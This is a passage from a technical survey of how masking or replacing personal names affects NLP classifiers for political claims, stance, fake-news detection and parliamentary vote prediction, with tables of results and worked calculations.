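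The middle group gained about seven claims with names masked and thirteen with names and pronouns masked, while frequent actors lost three or four. Both groups of less frequent actors improved under both kinds of masking, which makes a fluke less likely. However, the two masked classifiers share most of their training text, so their results aren't independent evidence.

Masking reversed the order of the groups instead of equalising them. Rare actors went from 3.5 points behind frequent ones to 2.9 points ahead, or 4.2 points ahead when pronouns were masked too. Perhaps the demands of rare actors are slightly easier to recognise from their wording, and this didn't show before masking because names helped the classifier with everyone else. Noise in a group of 122 would explain the reversal just as well.

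Both masked classifiers found a sentence that the unmasked classifier had missed, in which the Dresden church superintendent Christian Behr calls for charity and a readiness to talk. His name would have been unfamiliar to the unmasked classifier, whereas the placeholder has appeared before "calls for" many times.

In the other example, local residents and politicians from the far-right NPD protest against planned accommodation for refugees. This sentence contains no personal name, so masking can't have changed it, and the improvement must come from training. A classifier that can't use names has to give more weight to verbs such as "protested", which also helps with sentences without names.

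Adversarial training raised precision by five points and lowered recall by almost six. A person checking the output would have about 630 fewer passages to read but would miss about 100 more real claims. Ranked by F1 instead of F2, the adversarial classifier would have come first, with 54.9 against 52.2 for the unmasked one. But raising the confidence threshold for reporting a claim can trade recall for precision in any classifier, so these changes alone are weak evidence that the adversary removed a bias.

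Reweighting was meant to raise recall for rare actors but lowered it by 2.4 points, or about three claims, even though these actors' claims had the largest weights. One possible reason is that the classifier memorised the few heavily weighted sentences, names included, instead of learning anything that applied to other rare actors.

### From immigration to nuclear power

Dayanik and Padó then tested the same classifiers on another debate, about closing Germany's nuclear power stations. It followed the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011 and lasted four months. The classifiers had not been trained on any articles about nuclear power. The test data contain 828 articles from *Die Welt* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, with 934 claims by 348 actors.

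| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F2 | Recall, rare actors | Recall, middle group | Recall, frequent actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 19.8 | 40.4 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Names masked | 21.3 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Names and pronouns masked | 20.5 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Adversarial | 26.0 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| Reweighted | 22.8 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |

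The last three columns cover only actors who also appear in the immigration articles, grouped by how often they appear there. The gap between rare and frequent actors is wider than before, at 7.6 points without masking, but Dayanik and Padó don't say how many claims each group contains.

With names masked, the classifier found about 26 more of the 934 claims without raising more false alarms. This is a gain of 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the two classifiers' answers were independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both classifiers were tested on the same claims, so the gain is modest but believable. It is also small compared with the effect of changing the subject, which lowered the unmasked classifier's F2 score by 30 points. Masking names recovered 2.4 of those points.

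When pronouns were masked as well, recall for known actors rose by 1.3 points in the rare group and fell in the other two, but overall recall still rose by 1.8 points. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from claims whose actor was new to the classifier or did not appear inside the claim. Masking ought to help with these claims, because an unmasked classifier can't have learned anything about a name that wasn't in its training data.

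On the nuclear power debate, masking only names did better than masking both names and pronouns, the reverse of the result on immigration, so there is no good case for masking pronouns here. Adversarial training did worst, losing about ten points of recall for both frequent and rare actors.

The nuclear articles differ from the immigration articles in subject, newspaper and year, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain has to do with time. The test articles are also four years older than the training articles, so this isn't a temporal split. Angela Merkel was chancellor during both debates.

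Besides the new subject, the way the nuclear debate was coded also lowers precision. Haunss and Blessing (2024) explain in *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* that the coders recorded the same demand by the same actor only once per article. A classifier that finds the demand only in a different sentence is counted as making both a false alarm and a miss. When their own system matched an actor to the right demand, more than half the time it did so in a different sentence from the one the coders had marked. This coding rule lowers the scores of all five classifiers in the table and probably blurs the differences between them.

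### The step from claims to stance

Haunss and Blessing also trained a claim detector on the immigration articles, without masking names, and applied it to the nuclear debate. Ceron and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.78 for this approach on nuclear claims. Dayanik and Padó scored their results differently, so the figures can't be compared directly, but masking evidently isn't necessary for good transfer. Haunss and Blessing think their detector relies on verbs such as "demand", "criticise" and "warn". They expect masking actors to add a few points, but haven't tried it.

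Their system then classifies stance. It compares a sentence such as "Angela Merkel calls for a swift shutdown of all nuclear power plants" with two phrases, "swift nuclear phase-out" and "against a swift nuclear phase-out", and chooses the one that the sentence supports better. It classified 857 of 1,131 claims correctly, or 75.8%. Haunss and Blessing call this a very good result for such a simple method. However, 887 of the claims express support, so labelling every claim "support" would have been correct 78.4% of the time. The system identified only 102 of the 244 claims that express opposition.

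A politician's record could mislead a stance classifier at this step, and the nuclear debate would be a good test of that. In September 2010, Merkel's government extended the running times of Germany's nuclear power stations. Within a year, the same government had shut the eight oldest and decided to close the rest by the end of 2022. A classifier that learned ministers' positions from 2010 articles would have been wrong about nearly all of them after the reversal. Nobody seems to have compared results with masked and unmasked names on articles from before and after it.

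Masking names would also need more care for stance classification than for claim detection. A claim detector only has to identify that someone wants something, so every name can be replaced with the same [PERSON] placeholder. A stance classifier often has to distinguish between people, so each person would need their own placeholder, used consistently.

### Placeholders that give people away

A placeholder can itself become a shortcut. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) has language models play assigned personas and read posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties without being told who wrote them. Some names are replaced with placeholders, and about half of the posts contain at least one placeholder. The names of other politicians stay, because removing them would leave many posts, especially those on corruption, with hardly any content.

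One placeholder, [POLITICAL_ACTOR], occurs in 157 of 3,252 posts by the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, 661 of 2,915 by Alberto Núñez Feijóo and 283 of 1,132 by Santiago Abascal. In the two opposition leaders' posts, it almost always stands for Sánchez. A classifier trained on such posts could learn to associate [POLITICAL_ACTOR] with criticism of the government, as it would have done with his name. Masking everyone with the same placeholder makes this less likely, as long as the data aren't mostly about one person.

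### Adding facts about the speaker

Since 2020, interest has partly shifted towards giving classifiers more information about the speaker instead of less. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints*, Fadda, Motta and colleagues (2025) took 402 claims by 52 actors from British news articles on immigration and asked whether each claim matched each of nine viewpoints, such as restricting immigration or stressing its economic benefits. The classifier's input always included the actor's name, and some versions added a description from Wikidata, an open database, with the person's party, occupation and offices.

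The best classifier, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, reached an F1 score of 90.3 when given the text around the claim and 91.7 when also given the description. Adding the description to the surrounding text lowered the scores of all six smaller models, by 1.3 to 9.9 points. The training and test claims came from the same three months, so a speaker's party and past were about as reliable a guide as they would ever be. Fadda and colleagues acknowledge that such information may mislead the classifier when people depart from their usual positions.

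Their own example shows how quickly the facts can go out of date. The articles appeared between June and August 2023, when Keir Starmer led the opposition, but the description attached to his claims begins "Prime Minister of the United Kingdom since 2024".

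## Fake-news data across years: what happens when the facts about a name change

The labels in fake-news data are "real" and "fake" rather than stances, but the collections span many years and show how a name's link to a label changes over time. None of the German experiments measured that change.

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted names in news items from Weibo, a Chinese social network. One of the 29 items from 2010 to 2017 that named Donald Trump was fake (3%), compared with 67% of the 144 that named him in 2018. A classifier trained on the earlier items would have learned to treat his name as a sign of real news just before the link reversed.

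| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | Fake | Items, 2018 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Jack Ma | 28 | 57% | 10 | 30% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Apple | 66 | 62% | 86 | 74% |
| McDonald's | 24 | 54% | 53 | 100% |

The share of fake items in the whole collection fell from 25% to 20%, so a general rise in fake news can't explain these changes. The link between Trump's name and the label can change even if his views don't, because the label describes the news item. The link depends on which stories people invented about him in a given year and which of them ended up in the collection. One widely copied rumour could account for most of the 53 items about McDonald's. Zhu and colleagues chose these names as examples, so the average name probably changed less.

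The 29 items naming Trump make up 0.28% of the earlier data, almost the same share as the planted actors had in the film reviews that misled GPT-2. But one name can lower the overall score only to a limited extent. A classifier that labelled every 2018 item about Trump as real would misclassify roughly 96 of them, or 1.6% of all items from that year.

American data show a similar turnover of names. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, compared 23,786 statements checked by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, across three five-year periods. The names most common in false statements from 2010–2014 and from 2020–2024 had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The overlap for accurate statements was 0.24, so the news in general was about different people and places. The types of name,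 such as person or organisation, were far more stable, with an overlap of 0.81, but Schlicht expects them to be less useful for spotting misinformation.

### Finding the phrases that go with a label

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, looked for such links in four English collections. They use *diachronic bias* to mean that a classifier trained on news from one period misjudges news from another because the people and organisations in the news have changed.

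| Collection | Content | Years | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | Fact-checked claims | 2007–2015 | 3,803 | 4,058 |
| Horne17 | News on the US election | 2016 | 128 | 123 |
| Celebrity | Celebrity news | 2016–2017 | 250 | 250 |
| Constraint | Social media posts on Covid-19 | 2020 | 5,600 | 5,100 |

They ranked two-word phrases by *local mutual information* (LMI):

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log(*p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*))

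Here *w* is a phrase and *l* is a label. The first factor, *p*(*w*, *l*), is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences. *p*(*l* | *w*) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, and *p*(*l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences that have it.

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 phrase occurrences, half of them in fake items. A politician's name occurs 100 times, 90 of them in fake items. Then *p*(*w*, *l*) is 0.0009, and the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.5 is 0.588. The product is 0.000529, or 529 in millionths, the unit Murayama and colleagues use. A phrase such as "has been" that occurs 2,500 times, 52% of them in fake items, scores almost as high, at 510. A high score therefore doesn't mean the phrase is a strong cue in any single text.

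In the Covid posts, "donald trump" and "has been" are a real pair like this. Both score 569 for "fake", although 98% of the name's occurrences are in fake posts, compared with only 52% of the verb's. The name "bill gates" occurs only in fake posts. In the older fact-checked claims, the highest-scoring personal names are "barack obama" for "fake" and "mitt romney" for "real", both at 69%.

In the election articles, even the form of a name correlates with the label. "Donald trump" has the highest score for "fake", while 94% of the occurrences of "mr. trump" are in real articles. This is probably because some established newspapers put "Mr." before surnames, so the form indicates the kind of publisher. Masking only "Trump" would leave "Mr." in place and preserve part of this shortcut.

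### Deleting names, tagging them or replacing them with an office

Murayama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the original texts and on several masked versions. For the role labels they looked up each person in Wikidata and used an office the person had held or, failing that, an occupation. They used a copy of the database from about the time of the news, so that Obama in 2015 and Trump in 2020 would both become "President of the United States". Applied to an invented sentence from 2015, the main variants give:

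| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Obama met Merkel in Berlin. |
| Deletion | met in. |
| Type tags | PER met PER in LOC. |
| Role labels | President of the United States met Chancellor of Germany in Berlin. |
| Role labels plus deletion | President of the United States met Chancellor of Germany in. |

Deletion and type tags affect places and organisations as well as people. Role labels replace only people.

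Wikidata lists past offices alongside current ones, and the procedure sometimes picks the wrong one. In a false post from 2020 about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, it changed "PM Modi" to "PM" followed by the label for "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he left in 2014. The second most common role label in the election articles is "Attorney General of Arkansas", which presumably refers to Bill Clinton, who held that office in the 1970s. In the Covid posts, the third most common is "Mayor of London", probably for Boris Johnson, who was prime minister by then. A classifier can use a label that fits only one person in the data as it would use a name, so these replacements anonymise very little.

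*LiveFact* (2026), a fake-news benchmark for large language models, avoids the lookup. It prompts a language model to replace each real name with an obscure fictional one, such as "Korwin" for "Trump", and to leave roles, relationships, dates and numbers unchanged. A role label supplies the person's office, but with a fictional name the office appears only if the original text mentions it.

### Tests within a collection and across collections

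Murayama and colleagues first trained and tested on random parts of the same collection. The figures are accuracies.

| Collection | Original | Deletion | Type tags | Role labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | 0.681 | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
| Horne17 | 0.746 | 0.706 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| Celebrity | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| Constraint | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.967 |

Removing names lowered accuracy slightly in most cases, as one would expect in a same-period test. The figures for the two small collections are imprecise because Celebrity has only 100 test articles and Horne17 about 50, so a single article changes the Horne17 accuracy by about two points.

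Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019), in *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, found an early case of the same small drop in accuracy on Reddit, where masking names lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 72.7% at recognising sentences from suspected Russian influence accounts. Masking also lowered the false-alarm rate from 70.1% to 56.6% on sentences by ordinary native Russian speakers that contained names common in the campaign.

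Murayama and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other three collections. These are the results for classifiers trained on the fact-checked claims:

| Tested on | Original | Deletion | Type tags | Role labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horne17 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| Celebrity | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| Constraint | 0.530 | 0.664 | 0.680 | 0.689 |

On the Covid posts, the classifier trained on real names did no better than always answering "real", which would be right 52% of the time. Replacing names with role labels raised accuracy by 16 points. Most of that gain doesn't depend on knowing the person's office, because deleting every name raised accuracy by 13 points and replacing names with type tags raised it by 15.

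Role labels may also have helped by making a shortcut work for longer. Phrases such as "barack obama" and "says president" are associated with the label "fake" in the older claims, as is "donald trump" in the Covid posts. A classifier that learned to associate "President of the United States" with false claims from the Obama years will often be right about posts on Trump, because people spread false stories about whoever holds the office. Stance data lack this continuity. Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement and Trump took it out, so the same role label would appear on both sides of the issue.

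In the transfer to celebrity news, by contrast, the score fell from 0.660 to 0.590 with role labels. Murayama and colleagues suggest that the offices and occupations in the two collections have too little in common, but their figures give this little support. Of the role labels in the celebrity articles, 38.9% also occur in the fact-checked claims, compared with 35.3% of those in the Covid posts, where role labels helped most. Deletion, which uses no role labels, also scored 0.590. The loss is seven articles out of 100 and could be due to chance.

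Role labels beat the original names in nine of the twelve pairs of training and test collections, and the three exceptions were all tests on celebrity news. Classifiers trained on the celebrity articles had an accuracy on the Covid posts of 0.583 with real names, 0.763 with names deleted and 0.568 with type tags. Deletion and type tags remove nearly the same information, so a gap of almost 20 points between them suggests that results from only 400 training articles vary a lot by chance. The researchers' significance test doesn't cover this variation, because it compares two trained classifiers on the same items.

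### Splitting one collection by date

Going from fact-checked claims to Covid posts changes the topic and the kind of text as well as the year. In an appendix, Murayama and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of time by training on 3,508 MultiFC claims from 2012 to 2015 and testing on 2,389 from 2016 to 2018.

| Method | Accuracy on later claims |
|---|---|
| Original names | 0.639 |
| Deletion | 0.659 |
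| Type tags | 0.639 |
| Role labels | 0.664 |
| Role labels plus deletion | 0.671 |
| Role labels plus type tags | 0.644 |

Role labels gained 2.5 points here, compared with 16 on the Covid posts, so most of the improvement on those posts must have had causes other than the passing of time. Still, the gain here, about 60 more claims classified correctly, is statistically significant and comes from replacing people's names alone. It's less clear that including the person's office matters, because deletion did almost as well, with about 12 fewer correct answers, and the researchers didn't try replacing only people's names with a plain placeholder.

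Role labels lowered the score by 0.6 points in the random split of MultiFC but raised it by 2.5 points on later claims. They are therefore the better choice if more than about 19% of the texts come from the later period. This figure is rough because the two tests used different training data, but it is one of the few that anyone can calculate from real texts instead of planted names.

Topics and sources also change within a collection. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a benchmark for misinformation detectors, trains on one year and tests on others. It controls for changes in sources by testing only on articles from publishers that also appear in the training data. A similar rule would help with stance classification, because a newspaper that appears only in the later data may quote different politicians and describe them in different words.

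### Keeping the names and training a separate branch on them

Zhu and colleagues leave the names in the text. Their method, ENDEF, trains two branches side by side. One receives only the list of names, including places and companies, and the other receives the full text:

*r*_E = *f*_E(names)  and  *r*_P = *f*_P(full text)

Each branch produces a score that is positive for "fake" and negative for "real". During training, the method combines them into one probability:

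P("fake") = σ(*α* × *r*_P + (1 − *α*) × *r*_E)

The researchers set *α* to 0.8. Training minimises

total error = error of the combined prediction + *β* × error of the name branch alone

with *β* set to 0.2. The second term makes the name branch learn as much as it can from the names. To classify a new item, the method drops that branch and uses σ(*r*_P). CRAB, the counterfactual method for stance, instead subtracts what the text alone predicts.

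Of the 29 early items about Trump, 28 are real and one is fake, so the name branch should learn a score of about −3.33, the natural logarithm of 1/28. If the full-text branch currently gives one of these items −0.5, the combined score is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−3.33) = −1.07, a 26% probability of "fake". If the name branch gave zero, the probability would be 40%. The name score therefore makes the error smaller for real items and larger for the fake one, so the full-text branch learns less from each real item and more from the fake one.

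This slows the learning of the shortcut but doesn't prevent it, because the full-text branch still sees the names and the two weights add up to one. Suppose training continues until both branches fit the data perfectly. Let *N* be the score that the name alone justifies and *T* what the wording adds, and assume that the two are independent. The combined score must then equal *N* + *T*, while the name branch gives *N*, so

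*r*_P = (*N* + *T* − 0.2*N*) / 0.8 = *N* + 1.25*T*

The name keeps its full weight, and only the wording gains, by a quarter. For a later item about Trump with *N* = −3.33, this gives:

| Odds of "fake" from the wording | Ordinary classifier, *N* + *T* | ENDEF, *N* + 1.25*T* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | −1.95, "real" | −1.60, "real" |
| 20 to 1 | −0.34, "real" | 0.41, "fake" |

Predictions change only for items near the decision boundary. The researchers stopped training early, at the point where results on a separate validation set were best, so the full-text branch may have learned to rely on the name less than this calculation implies. But their validation items come from 2018, like the test items. Someone using the method on next year's news would have no labelled items from that year for deciding when to stop.

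### How much the name branch adds

Zhu and colleagues added the name branch to five detectors and tested them on Weibo and on GossipCop, an English collection of celebrity news, with training data ending in 2017 and test data from 2018. They report the offline results as macro-F1 scores averaged over ten runs. For the online test, they ran the detectors on ten months of 2021 data from their own detection system.

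| Detector | Weibo, without | Weibo, with | GossipCop, without | GossipCop, with | Online, relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.7172 | 0.7318 | 0.7730 | 0.7842 | 2.6% |
| EANN | 0.7162 | 0.7370 | 0.7926 | 0.7937 | 0.6% |
| BERT | 0.7601 | 0.7714 | 0.7873 | 0.7969 | 0.6% |
| MDFEND | 0.7051 | 0.7313 | 0.7905 | 0.7970 | 2.6% |
| BERT-Emo | 0.7586 | 0.7731 | 0.7912 | 0.8010 | 0.7% |

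Every score rose, even for EANN, which already uses adversarial training to suppress details of particular events, but the gains were small. BERT gained 1.1 points on Weibo, a relative gain of 1.5%, and its relative gain online was 0.6%. The researchers couldn't publish the absolute online scores for business reasons, but if BERT's was around 0.75, its online gain was about half a point.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on GossipCop to its longer articles, which average 606 words or tokens against 120 on Weibo and so contain more evidence besides names. That would fit the swap tests, in which names mattered most when the wording gave weak evidence. However, the researchers cut all texts off at a length of 170, which removed most of a typical GossipCop article.

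It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from the name branch, because the training included a second change, random masking. For each item, the researchers hid or deleted either random words or random names, each with a probability of 10%. This is a mild form of name anonymisation and could improve results on later data by itself. Zhu and colleagues report no experiment with only one of the two changes, so their results don't show which one helped.

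*MSynFD* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two-branch idea to the same Weibo and GossipCop data, but its extra branch receives keywords instead of names. Adding that branch lowered macro-F1 from 0.794 to 0.789 on Weibo and raised it from 0.812 to 0.816 on GossipCop. Keywords include emotional words such as "shock", which may be real evidence of a fake story, so discounting them could do harm where discounting names would not. Xiao and colleagues also gave the extra branch nine tenths of the weight in training, where Zhu and colleagues gave it one fifth. These results don't settle whether the branch helps when it receives names, but they are a reason not to credit the whole gain to it.

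FactGuard, a later detector, improved on BERT by more than ENDEF did (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It has a large language model extract the main content of an article and comment on its plausibility. In tests that again used later items, BERT scored 0.753 on a newer Weibo collection, ENDEF 0.765 and FactGuard 0.801. On GossipCop, the scores were 0.765, 0.768 and 0.805.

None of these papers reports separate accuracy for items whose names had switched between mostly real and mostly fake news, although the Weibo data would allow it. BERT's accuracy on Weibo rose from 84.7% to 85.5%, a net gain of about 28 items. If the 2018 items about Trump are spread evenly, the test set contains nearly 60 fake items about him. The entire gain could come from correcting half of these, or from a few corrections in each of many unrelated groups.

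The same equations would work for stance, with "for" and "against" in place of "fake" and "real". In the German data on arms deliveries, the name branch would learn to associate Baerbock with "for", and the full-text branch would learn more from the few sentences that name her but are labelled "against". As with masking, the method would need an exception for the name of a person who is the target.

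### Replacing names in Covid disinformation

In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) examined a successful classifier for Covid tweets using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. The classifier relied heavily on the marker for web links, and also on names such as Rwanda, Tanzania and Netflix. The researchers first removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user mentions, then replaced names with tags for person, organisation, place and other.

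On held-out tweets from the same collection, macro-F1 fell from 98.4 to 97.8 after the clean-up and to 96.3 after the names were gone as well. The researchers then trained and tested across three collections, comparing the original procedure with both changes together:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | CTF | 31.5 | 54.0 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.0 | 59.0 |
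| CTF | Constraint | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 31.0 | 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.2 | 52.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.4 | 66.7 |

González Silot and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 65.78%, but they mistakenly enter the rise from 30.95 to 41.89 as 1.29% when it is 35%. The corrected average is about 71%. Relative gains look large when the starting scores are so low. In absolute terms, the average rose by just under 20 points, from 37 to 57.

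Some of the starting scores are below the macro-F1 of about 34 that a classifier would get on Constraint by always answering "real". A score of 25 or 26 means that the classifier had learned cues that predicted the wrong label in the new collection. Those cues may not have been names. In Murayama and colleagues' analysis of the same Constraint posts, the phrase most closely tied to "real" was a pair of web links. Its LMI score was 1,378, more than twice that of "donald trump" for "fake". Removing the links may therefore explain much of the improvement.

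The COVID-19 Fake News collection comes closest to separating the two changes. Its creators had already removed links, hashtags and user mentions, so when it is used for training, most of the change in the training texts must come from the names. Accuracy on other collections was mixed, with the large gain on Constraint and a small loss on CTF. Macro-F1 on the collection's own test data fell from 99.1 to 90.3, a much larger drop than in the other same-period tests. The gain on Constraint isn't purely an effect of names, since the researchers also removed links and hashtags from the Constraint posts used for testing.

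All three collections are about the same pandemic, so the experiment tests whether a classifier works on tweets that somebody else collected, not whether it still works years later. The names that stood out in the SHAP analysis were mostly countries and companies, so the analysis gives little evidence about politicians' names.

### Other shortcuts in fake-news data

Names are only one of the shortcuts in these collections. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four others: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is. They arranged the data so that, for example, fake items were mostly negative in tone in the training set and mostly positive in the test set. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, was 89.7% accurate with a random training set of the same size, but 31.0% accurate when sentiment was reversed between training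 and test. On GossipCop, however, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 57.1%.

They then had a language model rewrite the texts to strengthen such links. With rewritten sentiment, BERT's average accuracy over sixteen collections fell from 78.1% to 9.1%. Three detectors designed to resist shortcuts scored only 8.9% to 17.0%. Two large language models given instructions but no training examples lost only two and six percentage points. They could not learn the planted link, but their accuracy also had less room to fall, since it started at 53.9% and 58.8%.

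Changing the text worked better than changing the detector. When a language model summarised every item before training and testing, BERT's accuracy on items with rewritten sentiment rose from 9.1% to 40.0%. That is still worse than guessing on balanced data, so the summaries evidently kept some of the sentiment cue.

Wan and colleagues mention names only as a subject of earlier research. Their design would work well for studying names, and it wouldn't need artificial data, because the link between Trump's name and the label reversed by itself in the Weibo collection. A researcher could train a model on the items up to 2017, with and without masked names, and score it only on the 144 items from 2018.

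## Parliamentary speeches: when knowing who speaks is real information

Members of parliament usually vote with their party, so a speaker's party is already good evidence of how they will vote, whereas a politician's name doesn't make a story about that politician true or false. Speeches labelled by vote therefore provide the strongest case against removing identity.

### Votes as labels

*Policy-focused Stance Detection in Parliamentary Debate Speeches* (Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro, 2022) introduced ParlVote+, a collection of 33,311 speeches from the British House of Commons between 1997 and 2019. Each example contains everything one member said in a debate, the motion (the proposal under debate), and the parties of the speaker and the proposer. The label, "for" or "against", is the member's vote on the motion.

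The target is the motion, and the label is the speaker's vote, so it describes the speaker, and the speech itself may express no stance. One example consists only of the words "Hear hear", which members call out to show agreement, yet its label is "against". A reader would need to know who was agreeing with whom to work out that vote. The motion may not help either, since Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro found that 75.8% of motions didn't contain enough information to show which policy was at issue.

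The same two researchers added labels by hand to an earlier collection, *A Sentiment-labelled Corpus of Hansard Parliamentary Debate Speeches*, because party loyalty constrains how members vote. These labels record what a reader takes the speech to mean, so the speaker's party would be closer to a shortcut for a classifier trained on them.

### Predicting votes from party alone

Cao and Drinkall (2024), in *Language Models Learn Metadata*, started with a model that ignores the speech altogether. It estimates

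P("for" | motion from party *m*, speaker from party *s*)

from how often members of party *s* voted for motions from party *m* in the training data. The result is a table with one cell for each pair of parties.

As an example with invented counts, if the training data contain 500 speeches by Liberal Democrats on Conservative motions, and the speaker voted for the motion in 350 cases, the cell for that pairing holds 350/500 = 0.70. The model then predicts "for" for every such speech and is right 70% of the time, as long as the pattern holds. The cell for Conservatives speaking on Conservative motions would be close to 1, so the model would rarely be wrong there.

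A second version has separate cells for different policies. It uses a policy's figure only where a statistical test shows that this figure differs from the general one for the two parties.

Cao and Drinkall fine-tuned MPNet, a relative of BERT, to include the speeches. They added party information either by attaching the probability from the table to the numbers MPNet computes from the text, or by putting the party's name in front of the text and leaving MPNet to learn what it implies. The table gives accuracies on a random split and on a temporal split, in which the training data end on 24 November 2015.

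| Input | Random split | Temporal split |
|---|---|---|
| Party only | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Party and policy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Text only | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Text with party probability | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Text with party name | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Text with party name and policy | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A model given only the speaker's party predicts votes better than one given only the speech, by 5 points on the random split and 9 on later motions. Adding the party's name to the text raises accuracy by 11 points on the random split and 12 on later motions. Party is therefore not a shortcut feature here, and removing it would make the classifier worse at predicting votes in both tests.

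Cao and Drinkall also report that party alone beats the best earlier system, which combined the text with a network of relations between politicians, but this holds only on the random split, where the earlier system scored 0.76. On later motions, the earlier system scored 0.74 and a successor 0.75, both above the party table's 0.73.

The party table gives every member of a party the same stance on a given motion, so it can't identify the few who break ranks, and they may be the people a political scientist most wants to find. *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* (2017) examines an extreme case, an Irish debate on a motion of confidence in which every vote followed from whether the speaker's party was in government. The researchers treated the votes as known and used the speeches to place each member somewhere between the two camps. Two of the ministers whose speeches leaned most towards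 the opposition were Ray Burke, who lost his post the following year, and Mary O'Rourke, who challenged for the party leadership months later. The researchers picked out these two cases afterwards, but a table of parties could not have singled out either minister.

### Why accuracy falls on later motions

Party information helps on later motions, but every fine-tuned model is less accurate on them. One reason is that relations between parties change. The Liberal Democrats governed with the Conservatives from 2010 to 2015, then returned to opposition. The training data cover the whole coalition but only about six months after it. If most Liberal Democrats then voted against Conservative motions, the cell for that pair of parties would give the wrong answer, as the weight on Minister A's name did after the reversal.

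That cell can't explain much of the overall loss, because the Liberal Democrats had only eight MPs after the 2015 election. Conservative rebellions over Brexit may have mattered more, but Cao and Drinkall don't break down the errors by party.

For the two largest parties, the table should stay fairly accurate when the government changes. Labour members presumably opposed most Conservative motions both before 2010, when Labour governed, and afterwards. A table based only on the speaker's party would be less reliable, since a party that supports most motions in government will oppose many in opposition. The relationship between two parties can outlast a change of government, so it is a more durable cue than a role label such as "minister".

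The other reason for the gap is that the random split puts speeches on the same motion in both the training and the test data, which makes the test too easy. The 23,181 speeches that Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro used for their own experiments average about 19 per debate. If 80% of speeches go into the training data at random, it will contain on average 14 of the other 18 speeches from a test speech's debate. A classifier can then recognise the motion and reuse what it has learned about that particular vote. If it also has the speaker's party, it can predict a Conservative's vote just from how the other Conservatives in the debate voted.

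The party table can hardly benefit from this because it has no information about which motion a speech concerns. Its loss of 7 points must therefore come mainly from differences between the two periods. The text-only model lost 11 points, and the extra 4 could reflect the loss of familiar motions, or new topics and vocabulary. The later speeches don't seem to be harder to understand, since GPT-4o, which had no training examples from these debates in its prompt, scored 0.66 on the text alone in both splits.

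Familiar motions may also explain why the better way of adding party information differs between the two splits. On the random split, putting the party's name in front of the text was 3 points better than attaching a probability, but on later motions it was 1 point worse. With the name, MPNet can learn how each party voted on each motion, which helps only if the same motion is also in the test set. However, the 1-point difference could be due to chance, because with roughly 3,300 test speeches each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

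A third split would separate the two causes. It would assign whole motions at random to the training or test data, so both sets would cover all the years but share no motions. Cao and Drinkall report no such test.

### How members give away their party

None of these experiments removed names from the speeches, and doing so would have left much of the party information in place. In the Commons, members rarely use each other's names. Under the House of Commons (2023) rules, they should call someone on the opposite benches "the honourable Member for" a constituency, and someone on their own side "my honourable friend". Ministers usually go by their office, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *Some Traditions and Customs of the House* (2010). Hansard, the official record, generally adds the member's name in brackets after the constituency.

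One speech that Cao and Drinkall use as an illustration refers to "my hon friend the member for aldershot". The speaker is a Conservative, and the phrase places the member for Aldershot on the same side. A classifier that has learned which party holds Aldershot can therefore infer the speaker's party, even though the phrase contains no personal name. The following invented sentence shows how much has to go before that information disappears:

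| What is masked | Text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | My hon. Friend the Member for Ockendon (Mr Bloggs) is right about the Minister's plan. |
| People | My hon. Friend the Member for Ockendon ([PERSON]) is right about the Minister's plan. |
| People and places | My hon. Friend the Member for [PLACE] ([PERSON]) is right about the Minister's plan. |
| All references to members | [MEMBER] is right about [MEMBER]'s plan. |

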